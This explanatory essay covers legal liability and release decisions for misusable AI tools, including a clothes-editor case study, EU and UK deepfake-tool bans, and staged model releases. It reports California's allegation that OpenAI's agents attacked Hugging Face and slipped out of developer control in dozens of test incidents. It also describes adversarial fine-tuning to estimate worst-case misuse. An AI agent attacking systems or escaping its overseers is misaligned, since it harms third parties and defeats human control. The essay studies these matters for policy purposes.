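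The evidence of that aim was strong. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service facing legal action. StreamCast planned to ask in an advertisement where those users would go when "the lights went off at Napster". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people downloaded more. The court said the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself, and that ordinary technical support and updates don't show a bad purpose either.

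A jury awarded record companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, over its customers' copyright infringement. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to that infringement. Seven held that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intends the infringement, and that there are only two ways to prove this intent: the company encouraged infringement, or it sold a service "tailored" to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough.

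Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. Her opinion gives the example of a customer who tells a new provider that a more careful one cut off his connection for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sign him up without risking liability. Sotomayor would have kept the older idea of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. But the knowledge has to be specific. In 2025 the court had rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers, although there was little doubt the companies knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully.

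### What these cases would mean for the clothes editor

By analogy with Sony, the shop would not be liable, because its editor has an obvious lawful use. An app advertised as a way to undress women would look more like Grokster, even if some people used it on themselves. The analogy with Cox is more troubling, because the shop could receive thousands of complaints, act on very few, and still not "intend" what its users did.

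That result conflicts with the moral argument about ignoring reports, and Ochoa criticises the court on similar grounds. Sony had no further contact with buyers after selling them a recorder, so it couldn't know who would infringe. A company that provides a service has a continuing relationship with its users, and can cut one off once it learns what that user is doing. Releasing an AI model with open weights resembles selling the recorder, while offering a model as a public service resembles providing the internet connection.

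The analogy also fails because Cox carried data and couldn't directly control how people used the connection. The clothes editor receives each photo and makes each picture, so the shop can inspect both. In the Sony case, the court distinguished the Betamax from the *Ben Hur* film partly because the film's producer had supplied the infringing work itself. An image tool that draws the fake nude is arguably closer to the film than to the Betamax.

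These decisions are about copyright, where the typical loss is money and Congress has written detailed rules. They don't establish when a company must pay for injuries or when it has misled its customers.

Copyright law has also given companies a reason to avoid control. Napster kept a central index of its users' files, which helped the courts hold it responsible. Grokster and StreamCast then built software without one. An AI company could be tempted to avoid control too, by publishing its model's weights or keeping no records of what its users do. A good liability rule would have to keep developers from gaining by choosing not to know how their tools are used.

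### Foreseeable misuse in product liability

Product liability depends on whether a product was unreasonably dangerous, so the maker's purpose matters less. In 1966 an American appeals court ruled for General Motors because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later another appeals court disagreed, and its view prevailed. It held that crashes are foreseeable even though they are not a car's purpose, so the company had to take reasonable care to make them less harmful.

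The drivers in those cases crashed by accident. American courts have been more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when a stranger deliberately uses a working product to hurt someone.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. Member states have until the same date to change their own laws, but some countries pass such laws late. An injured person normally can't sue a company under a directive itself, so in those countries she would have to wait for the national law.

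Under the directive, a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts decide whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account its presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use. Several of the rules would help the classmate:

- She can claim although she never used the editor.
- Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised.
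- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because another person's act also contributed to the damage.
- The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to her by contract.

The third rule departs sharply from Hart and Honoré, since the teenager's free choice wouldn't reduce what the shop owes the victim. But she would still have to show that the editor was defective. The directive's introduction extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children or of a machine operator who loses concentration. It isn't clear that courts will include a teenager who sets out to humiliate someone. Damage to the victim's privacy or reputation also doesn't count on its own, although it may be most of what she has lost.

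The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which gives hobbyists some protection. A student who gives away her image program would usually fall outside these rules, but a shop that built the same program into its website could be liable for the result.

### What a usage policy does and doesn't shift

Most AI companies publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. The clothes shop's policy might forbid photos of other people and any sexual content. With a policy in place, the shop can close an account without an argument, honest customers learn where the limits are, and a court has some evidence of what the shop intended. Cox's contracts banned copyright infringement, and the Supreme Court counted the company's warnings and suspensions as signs that it had not encouraged infringement.

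But a policy is an agreement between the shop and its users. The classmate never agreed to it, so it can't take away her rights. It also doesn't make the picture harder to produce, and the teenager will probably tick the box without reading the policy.

A policy can count against a company. If the shop bans photos of other people, it has shown that it foresaw this misuse. If it then receives 200 complaints and suspends nobody, the ban seems to protect the shop more than the people in the photos.

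Under the AI Act, a policy can move duties from one company to another. Anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the duties of its provider, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. Suppose a recruitment agency uses the clothes editor to see how applicants would look in a hotel uniform, and ranks them by the results. Because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as managing its risks and checking its data.

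Under Article 25 of the Act, the original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and hand over information, but not if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence saying so in the shop's terms could therefore save the shop a lot of work and leave the agency without documents it needs.

Customers may take on these duties without noticing. One lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters calls the rule a "massive time bomb". If a single employee screens job applications with a general chatbot, against the chatbot company's policy, the employer might become a provider before any manager knows. It is unclear whether one employee's misuse would be enough. A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

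Lawyers also disagree about how to interpret a policy that allows a high-risk use. A chatbot company can argue that it merely failed to forbid the use and did not design the product for it. A regulator might reply that listing the use as acceptable made it part of the product's purpose. Some companies have avoided the dispute by banning all high-risk uses, and some customers now compare these bans before choosing a supplier.

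None of this covers the teenager. He isn't acting professionally, and making a fake nude doesn't turn the editor into a high-risk system, such as one used for recruitment. The rule on changed purposes divides duties between businesses and isn't a protection against abuse.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, following one by Florida in June. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that it has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI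 misled consumers about these risks.

The states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the suits also concern agents that break into computers.

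OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take a break and extra protection for younger users. It acknowledged that no system is perfect and said it wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

These claims mostly don't raise the question in the Cox case. The states accuse OpenAI of designing a harmful product and misdescribing it, which would be OpenAI's own wrongdoing rather than its users'. A user who asks for medical advice and follows it is also doing roughly what the product invites people to do. The states also allege that someone used ChatGPT to help plan an attack, and the free-choice argument is much stronger there. A court may therefore treat the harms in the complaint quite differently from one another.

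California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents, rather than a human misuser, attacked Hugging Face during a test. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. California also says in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

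The state relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations: 100 by each entity would come to $500,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while a million by each would come to $5 billion.

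OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to recognise when agents act against its instructions.

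The point about other labs could help OpenAI, because courts often compare a company's precautions with what is normal in its industry. It could also count against the company, since a problem every lab had identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Common practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

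## How do the EU and UK laws of 2026 on sexual deepfake tools draw the line?

In 2026 the EU and the UK passed laws against tools that make fake nudes. Earlier laws dealt mostly with the people who made or shared such pictures, and victims could often do nothing until the harm had happened. The new laws also apply to developers, so lawmakers had to distinguish "undressing" apps from the many ordinary image tools that could do the same.

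### Why a ban on undressing apps wasn't enough

Grok is an example of why that separation is difficult. From late December 2025, X users replied to women's photos by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. In January 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

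Grok is a general chatbot that people also use to summarise the news or write code. A law against apps whose purpose is to undress people in photos might not have covered it, although it had produced fake sexual images on a scale that few dedicated apps could match.

The Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act in November 2025, and EU lawmakers later added their ban to it. The UK government announced a ban on "nudification" tools in December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, so the scandal did not prompt both laws. But it did make a rule based only on a tool's purpose much harder to defend.

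### Two ways to break the EU ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

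Read literally, this would cover almost every capable image model. A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), therefore limits what counts as an unlawful release. In the first case, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. As in the rest of the Act, a regulator would look for that purpose in the adverts and instructions, so a website that offers to remove the clothes from any photo would break the ban even if its owner called it an art project.

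The second case applies whatever the tool is for, but only if all of these are true:

- The tool's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
- The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

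This case depends partly on what a system can do, but capability alone doesn't break the law. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs published with the regulation, makes clear that providers may still develop models technically able to make such images. They may not release a system that lets ordinary users exploit that ability without adequate protection.

"Foreseeable" is the easiest condition to apply, because after nine years of abuse no maker of a photo editor can claim to be surprised by it. "Reproducible" probably excludes a nude that appears by accident in one request out of 50,000 and that nobody can produce again. A nude produced by wording that works one time in three is reproducible, because the user can try again.

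"Significant technical modification" is harder to interpret. Under Recital 12, providers should plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't need such a modification, which includes rewording a request. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photos surely counts as significant. Deleting the few lines of code that ran the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion is a less clear case. It changes the software, but a beginner could do it in a minute by following instructions, so a court might well decide that it isn't significant.

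The line is harder to draw once a skilled hobbyist has done the work of retraining a model and shared the result, because later users only have to download a file. The original developer would be safe if a court considered the hobbyist's work, but if it considered what the latest user has to do, supplying the original model could become unlawful because of something a stranger had added to it.

### When are safeguards adequate?

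Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use. Some change the model itself, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse. Others surround it, such as filters on requests and results, usage restrictions, systems that detect abuse, and a way for people to report it. The list doesn't include labelling a picture as artificial. (A separate duty to mark AI-generated material in a machine-readable way now covers older systems too, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains.)

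The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system will make them. A provider that uses the same measures as other providers can therefore still fall short if those measures don't work.

The recital seems less strict than the article it explains, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome. Suppose a general image service handles a million edits a month, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to undress someone. A filter that stops 60% of those attempts lets 400 pictures through. One that stops 99% may be as good as anyone can manage, but it still leaves ten victims a month. Neither the article nor the recital sets a required success rate, though a regulator would probably accept the second filter and reject the first.

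The duty continues after release. A provider that runs its tool through a website can see what users do, and Recital 12 suggests that it should have ways to track and report misuse. If the clothes shop received 200 complaints about its editor and did nothing, it would have failed to correct reported misuse. Cox, the internet provider, won its copyright case despite knowing about far more than 200 infringements, but the shop could not rely on the same argument under the EU ban.

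### Which pictures and which users count?

The ban covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recital excludes cartoons, as well as partly nude pictures that show none of these parts.

The ban would therefore not cover many of the pictures that X users asked Grok to make, because they showed women in bikinis. It might still cover some of the skimpier ones, because it refers to exposed buttocks. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake picture of her in a bikini may feel much the same humiliation as she would from a fake nude, but extending the ban to swimwear would have caused trouble for shops that sell it.

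The recital gives try-on applications as an example of what the ban doesn't cover, provided that they don't expose intimate parts or that the person shown has explicitly consented. If the clothes shop's editor produces nudes on request, describing it as a try-on tool doesn't protect it.

The rule for people who use a tool is simpler. They break it only if they use the tool for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Making it by accident doesn't break the rule, and neither does lawful use of a tool with poor safeguards. The teenager probably falls outside the ban, because this rule applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using a system for personal, non-professional activity. His case would fall under national criminal law instead.

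According to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, it has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

### The UK's reasonable-person test

The UK's law against the tools themselves, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), came into force on 29 June. In England and Wales, it criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, and it counts as a generator if it is for creating fake intimate images of a person or for helping someone else create them.

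A tool is "for" that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A jury could consider the tool's name, its adverts, its default settings and perhaps what most of its customers do with it. The test doesn't depend on the developer's private intentions, and capability alone isn't enough to meet it. The test is close to the American idea of "objective intent" for medical devices.

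A developer who meets that test can avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. Consent is relevant only to this defence. The maker of an app for consenting couples could therefore be prosecuted, and would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to keep out photos of other people.

Under the EU's second case, missing safeguards are part of what makes a general tool unlawful. Under section 99, a court considers the developer's precautions as a defence only after deciding that the tool is for making fake nudes. If the tool is a general image editor with no filter, the court might never reach the question of precautions. Prosecutors could argue that the missing filter is one of the circumstances a reasonable person would consider, especially if the developer knew what its customers were doing,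 but this argument is less certain to succeed than a case under the EU rule.

The laws also treat failed precautions differently. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and users still find an easy way to make nudes, the developer would satisfy the UK defence. In the EU, it might have to withdraw or repair the tool, because the safeguards also have to work.

The UK is stricter on private tools. A programmer who builds an undressing app and shows it to nobody has still "made" one, which is enough under section 99. The EU ban applies only once someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

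The penalties suit different kinds of offender. Section 99 carries up to three years in prison, and a director or manager who consented to a company's offence can be convicted along with the company. The maximum EU fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure applies, as Jarovsky points out. An undressing website with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, so its owner would surely worry more about prison. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million.

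### Images of children

A different part of the UK Act, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), deals with tools for making child sexual abuse images. The section makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for that use, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that somebody has "made or adapted" for it. The maximum sentence is five years. The section was not in force on 28 July 2026, though making the images was already a crime.

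Under section 72, someone who possesses or supplies such a tool has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A separate defence covers people who receive one unasked and don't keep it for long. The section contains no reasonable-person test and no defence of having taken reasonable steps.

The word "adapted" is the most useful one for open models. A hobbyist who retrains a general image model to produce abuse images has adapted it, and anyone who keeps a copy of the new version possesses it. The original model's developer has done neither, as long as it made the model for other purposes. Many copies are on private computers, so the ban on possession covers people who would be very hard to catch for supplying anything.

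| | EU ban | UK section 99 | UK section 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people; child abuse material | Fake intimate images | Child abuse images |
| Main test | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards | What a reasonable person would think the tool is for | Whether someone made or adapted the tool for this use |
| Role of safeguards | Adequate ones make a general tool lawful | Taking all reasonable steps is a defence | No such defence |
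| Keeping a copy | Not banned in itself | Not a crime in itself | A crime |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Three years in prison | Five years in prison |
| In force | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Not by 28 July 2026 |

### Four tools under each law

These results are predictions, because courts have had almost no time to interpret any of the three provisions.

| Tool | EU ban | UK section 99 | UK section 72, once in force |
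|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing app | Banned for its purpose | A crime, unless the maker took all reasonable steps | A crime if someone made or adapted it for images of children |
| General image service with weak filters | Banned until the filters are good enough | Probably no crime, unless its features or adverts suggest sexual use | Probably no crime |
| Open-weights model that makes nudes only after retraining | Original release probably lawful | Probably no crime for the developer, but a crime for whoever adapts it to make nudes | A crime for whoever adapts it for abuse images or keeps such a version |
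| Clothes editor | Lawful if ordinary users can't get nudes from it | Probably no crime | No crime |

For the dedicated app, the main argument will be about consent. A provider can lawfully offer a tool for intimate images of people who agree, but Recital 12 requires a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that agreement. A box saying "I have permission" records only the uploader's claim, and the classmate would never see it. A live check that the person in the photo is the person at the camera would be much better evidence, though it would involve some loss of privacy.

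EU and UK law differ most on the general image service. The service resembles Grok and closely fits the EU's second case. In the UK, its owner can say the tool is for holiday photos and birthday cards, and most reasonable people would agree. Prosecutors would have a better case if the service included a mode that the company advertised for sexual content. Without something like that, they would probably have to rely on other laws, such as those on online platforms.

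Whether the developer of the open-weights model is within the law depends on how much work it takes to retrain the model, not just on whether misusers have to alter it. The clearest example of "significant technical modification" is a model whose developer removed nude pictures from the training data, and which needs substantial retraining to produce them. A model that can already produce nudes, but refuses until someone changes one setting, looks much more like the general service with weak filters.

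It is also unclear whether the EU ban covers a model on its own. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model needs further parts, such as an interface, to become a system. But Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing corrective measures, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems also doesn't apply to banned practices.

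The shop's legal risk depends heavily on the design of its clothes editor. If the editor can add only garments from the catalogue and a filter checks each result, the shop is unlikely to break any of the three provisions. Suppose the shop then adds a text box, and "make it see-through" produces a nude one time in four. That outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and takes no technical modification, so the shop could break the EU ban even though it sincerely built the product for coats. If the classmate is under 18, the parallel ban on child abuse material also applies. The shop would probably still not break Section 99, because a reasonable person would see a clothes shop.

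For the clothes editor, the EU ban matches the risk more closely. Its second case covers what the tool can do, what people will foreseeably do with it, and how well the developer has prevented that. The UK test mostly identifies tools that are openly made for sexual deepfakes. That test is a reasonable basis for sending someone to prison, but a poor way to make a careless company install a filter.

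### Are the standards too vague?

Developers can't tell exactly where the limit is from the words "reasonable", "adequate" and "significant", which is a serious objection to a criminal law. Section 99 doesn't expressly require prosecutors to show that the developer intended anyone to make fake nudes, only that a reasonable person would see the tool as intended for that. The defence requires *all* reasonable steps, so a developer who overlooked one can't rely on it.

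Companies had to comply with both laws before they could read the final official guidance. The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), its guidance for the police, on 15 October, three and a half months after section 99 came into force. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU ban the day it began to apply, and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The final EU guidelines will probably not be binding. The Commission describes its earlier guidelines on banned AI practices as non-binding and says the EU's Court of Justice has the last word.

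Defenders of the broad wording can reply that a precise list of filters would be out of date within a year, and that companies would do only what was on the list. Product-safety law has used words like "reasonable" for decades. This argument is fair for the EU ban, where the usual penalty is a fine and a regulator can ask for improvements first. It is weaker for section 99, though the reasonable-person test should keep most honest developers out of court.

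Developers can also reduce the uncertainty by keeping evidence, which helps under both laws. A developer that wrote down its misuse cases before launch, tested its filter and kept dated results could show a regulator that its safeguards work, and show a jury which steps it took. This would be much harder without records, even if the developer had done the same work.

### The burden on open-source developers

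Open-source developers have the more specific complaint that most of the safeguards in Recital 12 depend on controlling a service, which they no longer do once they publish a model's weights. They are left mainly with refusal training, which people who want to misuse the model can often undo, and careful data cleaning, which is expensive for a small team.

The recital partly addresses this. When users get round a safeguard, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given its system and how it distributed it. An open-source developer might publish a safer version and a warning, without having to retrieve the old copies. But the article makes no such allowance for a model that can undress people in images as soon as someone downloads it.

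Others think the law is too lenient on open models. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) called for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. A hobbyist who retrains a model to make nudes and gives it away may not be "placing it on the market", because the AI Act ties that phrase to commercial activity. Section 99 has no such condition, so the same hobbyist would commit a crime in England. On this point, the UK law is better suited to how people spread such models.

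The first complaint is about the developer of a general model, and the second is about a hobbyist who altered that model. Lawmakers could extend the ban to the hobbyist without adding to the original developer's duties.

### Websites that stayed online

The publication Indicator tested the ten most-visited undressing websites on the morning the EU ban took effect and found that nine still opened in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

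The sites' main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-ups asking users to confirm that they had consent. Indicator's reporters uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free.

This is strong evidence that the sites weren't checking much, but it doesn't quite prove that they broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture didn't exist. The reporters had good reason not to upload a real woman's photo without her consent, and regulators will face the same difficulty. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or letting them test with real photos donated by volunteers.

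Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, had promised it would stop the abuse "at source". A test on the first morning can't show whether the law eventually will. But the final text had been public since July, and the websites' owners evidently didn't expect anyone to act quickly.

They may have been right. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, and the regulation attributes some of the AI Act's earlier problems to delays in setting up national oversight. Many of the sites operate from outside the EU, where fines are hard to collect. The UK has a similar problem. Section 99 applies to British people and companies that act abroad, but in practice the police may be unable to act against a foreign owner abroad, even when the site serves British customers.

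Regulators and prosecutors can also target the companies that undressing sites depend on. On 2 December, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, using the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Indicator found that the websites still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying adverts for the platform behind one of the sites. Under section 99, a British prosecutor could go further and charge a company that stores an undressing tool for a customer. The company is protected only while it doesn't know what the tool is, and has to remove it promptly once it does.

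The EU ban on AI systems probably doesn't cover "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing app beside a politician's biography or portrait but make no images themselves. Shultz, who also worked on Indicator's test, and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 on such pages. Eight members, all women, appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. Shultz and colleagues want lawmakers to extend the ban to gateway pages. Section 99 might already apply to them, because it covers a service that is for "facilitating the creation" of fake intimate images, and the pages seem to have no other purpose.

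## How do developers turn these judgements into a release decision?

After judging a tool's purpose, likely misuse and capability, a developer still has to decide who gets to use it. Tse and colleagues suggest that the decision is often about how to release a model rather than whether to release it, because restricted forms of release can keep many of the benefits of openness with less risk. Some forms are also easier to reverse than others.

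### From the most reversible option to the least

| Option | What it takes to undo | Findings that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Switching the tool off | Tests can't rule out severe misuse, or the safeguards aren't ready |
| Vetted users | Ending each user's access | A dangerous ability is valuable to people the developer can identify, such as security teams |
| Public service with safeguards | Closing or limiting the service | Most uses are harmless, the filters survive determined attempts, and the developer can spot misuse |
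| Open weights | Nothing the developer can do | The risk stays acceptable after someone removes the safeguards |

Withdrawing access to a tool doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. The clothes shop can close its editor in a minute, but it can't retrieve a picture that pupils have passed around. Even internal use isn't fully reversible, because a thief who copies a model's weights can publish them.

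A developer that is unsure can start with a reversible option and learn from it. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model as open weights has an 80% chance of bringing $10 million of net benefit a year and a 20% chance of doing $30 million of net harm a year. Over five years, publishing the weights now has an expected value of $10 million (0.8 × $50 million − 0.2 × $150 million), which seems to favour release.

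Now suppose the developer first runs the model as a public online service for a year. That year brings $6 million of benefit if the model is safe and $10 million of harm if it isn't. The developer then knows whether the model is safe, and either publishes the weights for the remaining four years if it is or closes the service if it isn't. The expected value rises to $34.8 million (0.8 × $46 million − 0.2 × $10 million), mostly because the developer can stop. The calculation assumes that a year of service shows whether the model is safe. It might not, because people can do things with open weights that they can't do through a website.

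Tse and colleagues sort candidates for open-weight release into three zones. Developers can release the weights of a "green" model immediately, but only if its risk stays broadly acceptable after someone has retrained it for harm. A "yellow" model needs a restricted or staged release. For a "red" model, the developer suspends release and evaluates it again. The green test is demanding because it doesn't count filters, account checks or monitoring, the safeguards that developers of public services rely on most.

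### Deciding the clothes-editor case

The shop had planned to delay its launch if the filter missed more than five of 500 test photos. That limit is too generous because it allows a 1% miss rate. At that rate, if 50 of the first 100,000 customers each try 20 times to undress someone in a photo, about ten pictures will get through.

Suppose the filter misses none of the 500. It could still be imperfect, because a filter with a true miss rate of 0.6% would pass such a test about one time in 20. At that rate, the same 1,000 tries would produce about six pictures. If the shop also suspends an account after three suspicious requests, the 50 misusers would have 150 tries in total and produce about one picture, provided they don't open new accounts.

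The shop's other invented test results are worse. With its safeguards removed, the model undressed a mannequin in 14 of 20 tries. With a text box, testers got a nude result one time in four. The shop can therefore make a different decision for each part of the tool:

| Part of the tool | Main finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Makes nudes once the safeguards are gone | Don't publish |
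| Text box | Ordinary wording defeats the filter | Internal only, with photos of hired models |
| Licence for other retailers | A retailer could add its own text box | A few vetted firms, whose contracts forbid changes and require them to pass on complaints |
| Catalogue-only editor | No misses in 500 tests | Public service with a filter and account limits, starting with a tenth of customers |

If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to enforce the filter and the account limits. Withholding the weights does the public little harm, since anyone who wants to build a shopping tool can already use other image models.

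Someone at the shop might still object that helping shoppers choose a coat doesn't justify humiliating even one classmate. The shop could address most of this objection by replacing photo uploads with a gallery of hired models with different builds. Shoppers would lose the pleasure of seeing themselves in the coat, but they would still learn roughly how it hangs. If the real filter performs worse than the one described here, the gallery is the better product.

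### GPT-2: one model in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a small version with 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, and its main evidence was how convincing the model's text looked.

OpenAI published two larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November. Outside researchers studied the model between stages. In one survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step seemed to add little credibility. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

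By then, two researchers from Brown University had already trained and published their own copy of the full model, so from August onwards a determined person could get a copy even though OpenAI was still withholding the original.

People still disagree about whether the caution made sense. In *darios weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) recalls wondering whether withholding GPT-2 was meaningful. The lack of reported misuse doesn't settle the question, because the strongest version was unavailable for most of that year. But releasing the model in stages split one irreversible decision into four smaller ones, so OpenAI could have stopped after any of the first three.

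### gpt-oss: retraining a model as a misuser would

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company feared that someone would retrain them to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before the release, Eric Wallace and four colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how much help the models could give after such retraining, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

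OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, it used relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. For cyberattacks, it used security puzzles in which the model could run programs. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

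This was a much better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, since refusals are easy to remove from an open model. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case testing necessary before any open release of a highly capable model. They divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like an AI company's. A developer has to plan for the most capable group even if it worries mostly about ordinary users, because they can download any altered model that a more capable group shares.

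The test had limits. OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold. Its researchers were probably more skilled than nearly any misuser, but a misuser has years to work on the weights. The result also applies only to the tools available in August 2025. Anyone can now connect the same weights to better agent software, and OpenAI can't see who does.

### Claude Mythos: one model for two groups of users

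Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. The company feared that attackers would use them to find and exploit software flaws. By the announcement on 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Instead, it gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, which also included more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more,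 in over 15 countries.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Partners received Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and security teams and biologists have to apply for the version with fewer limits. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

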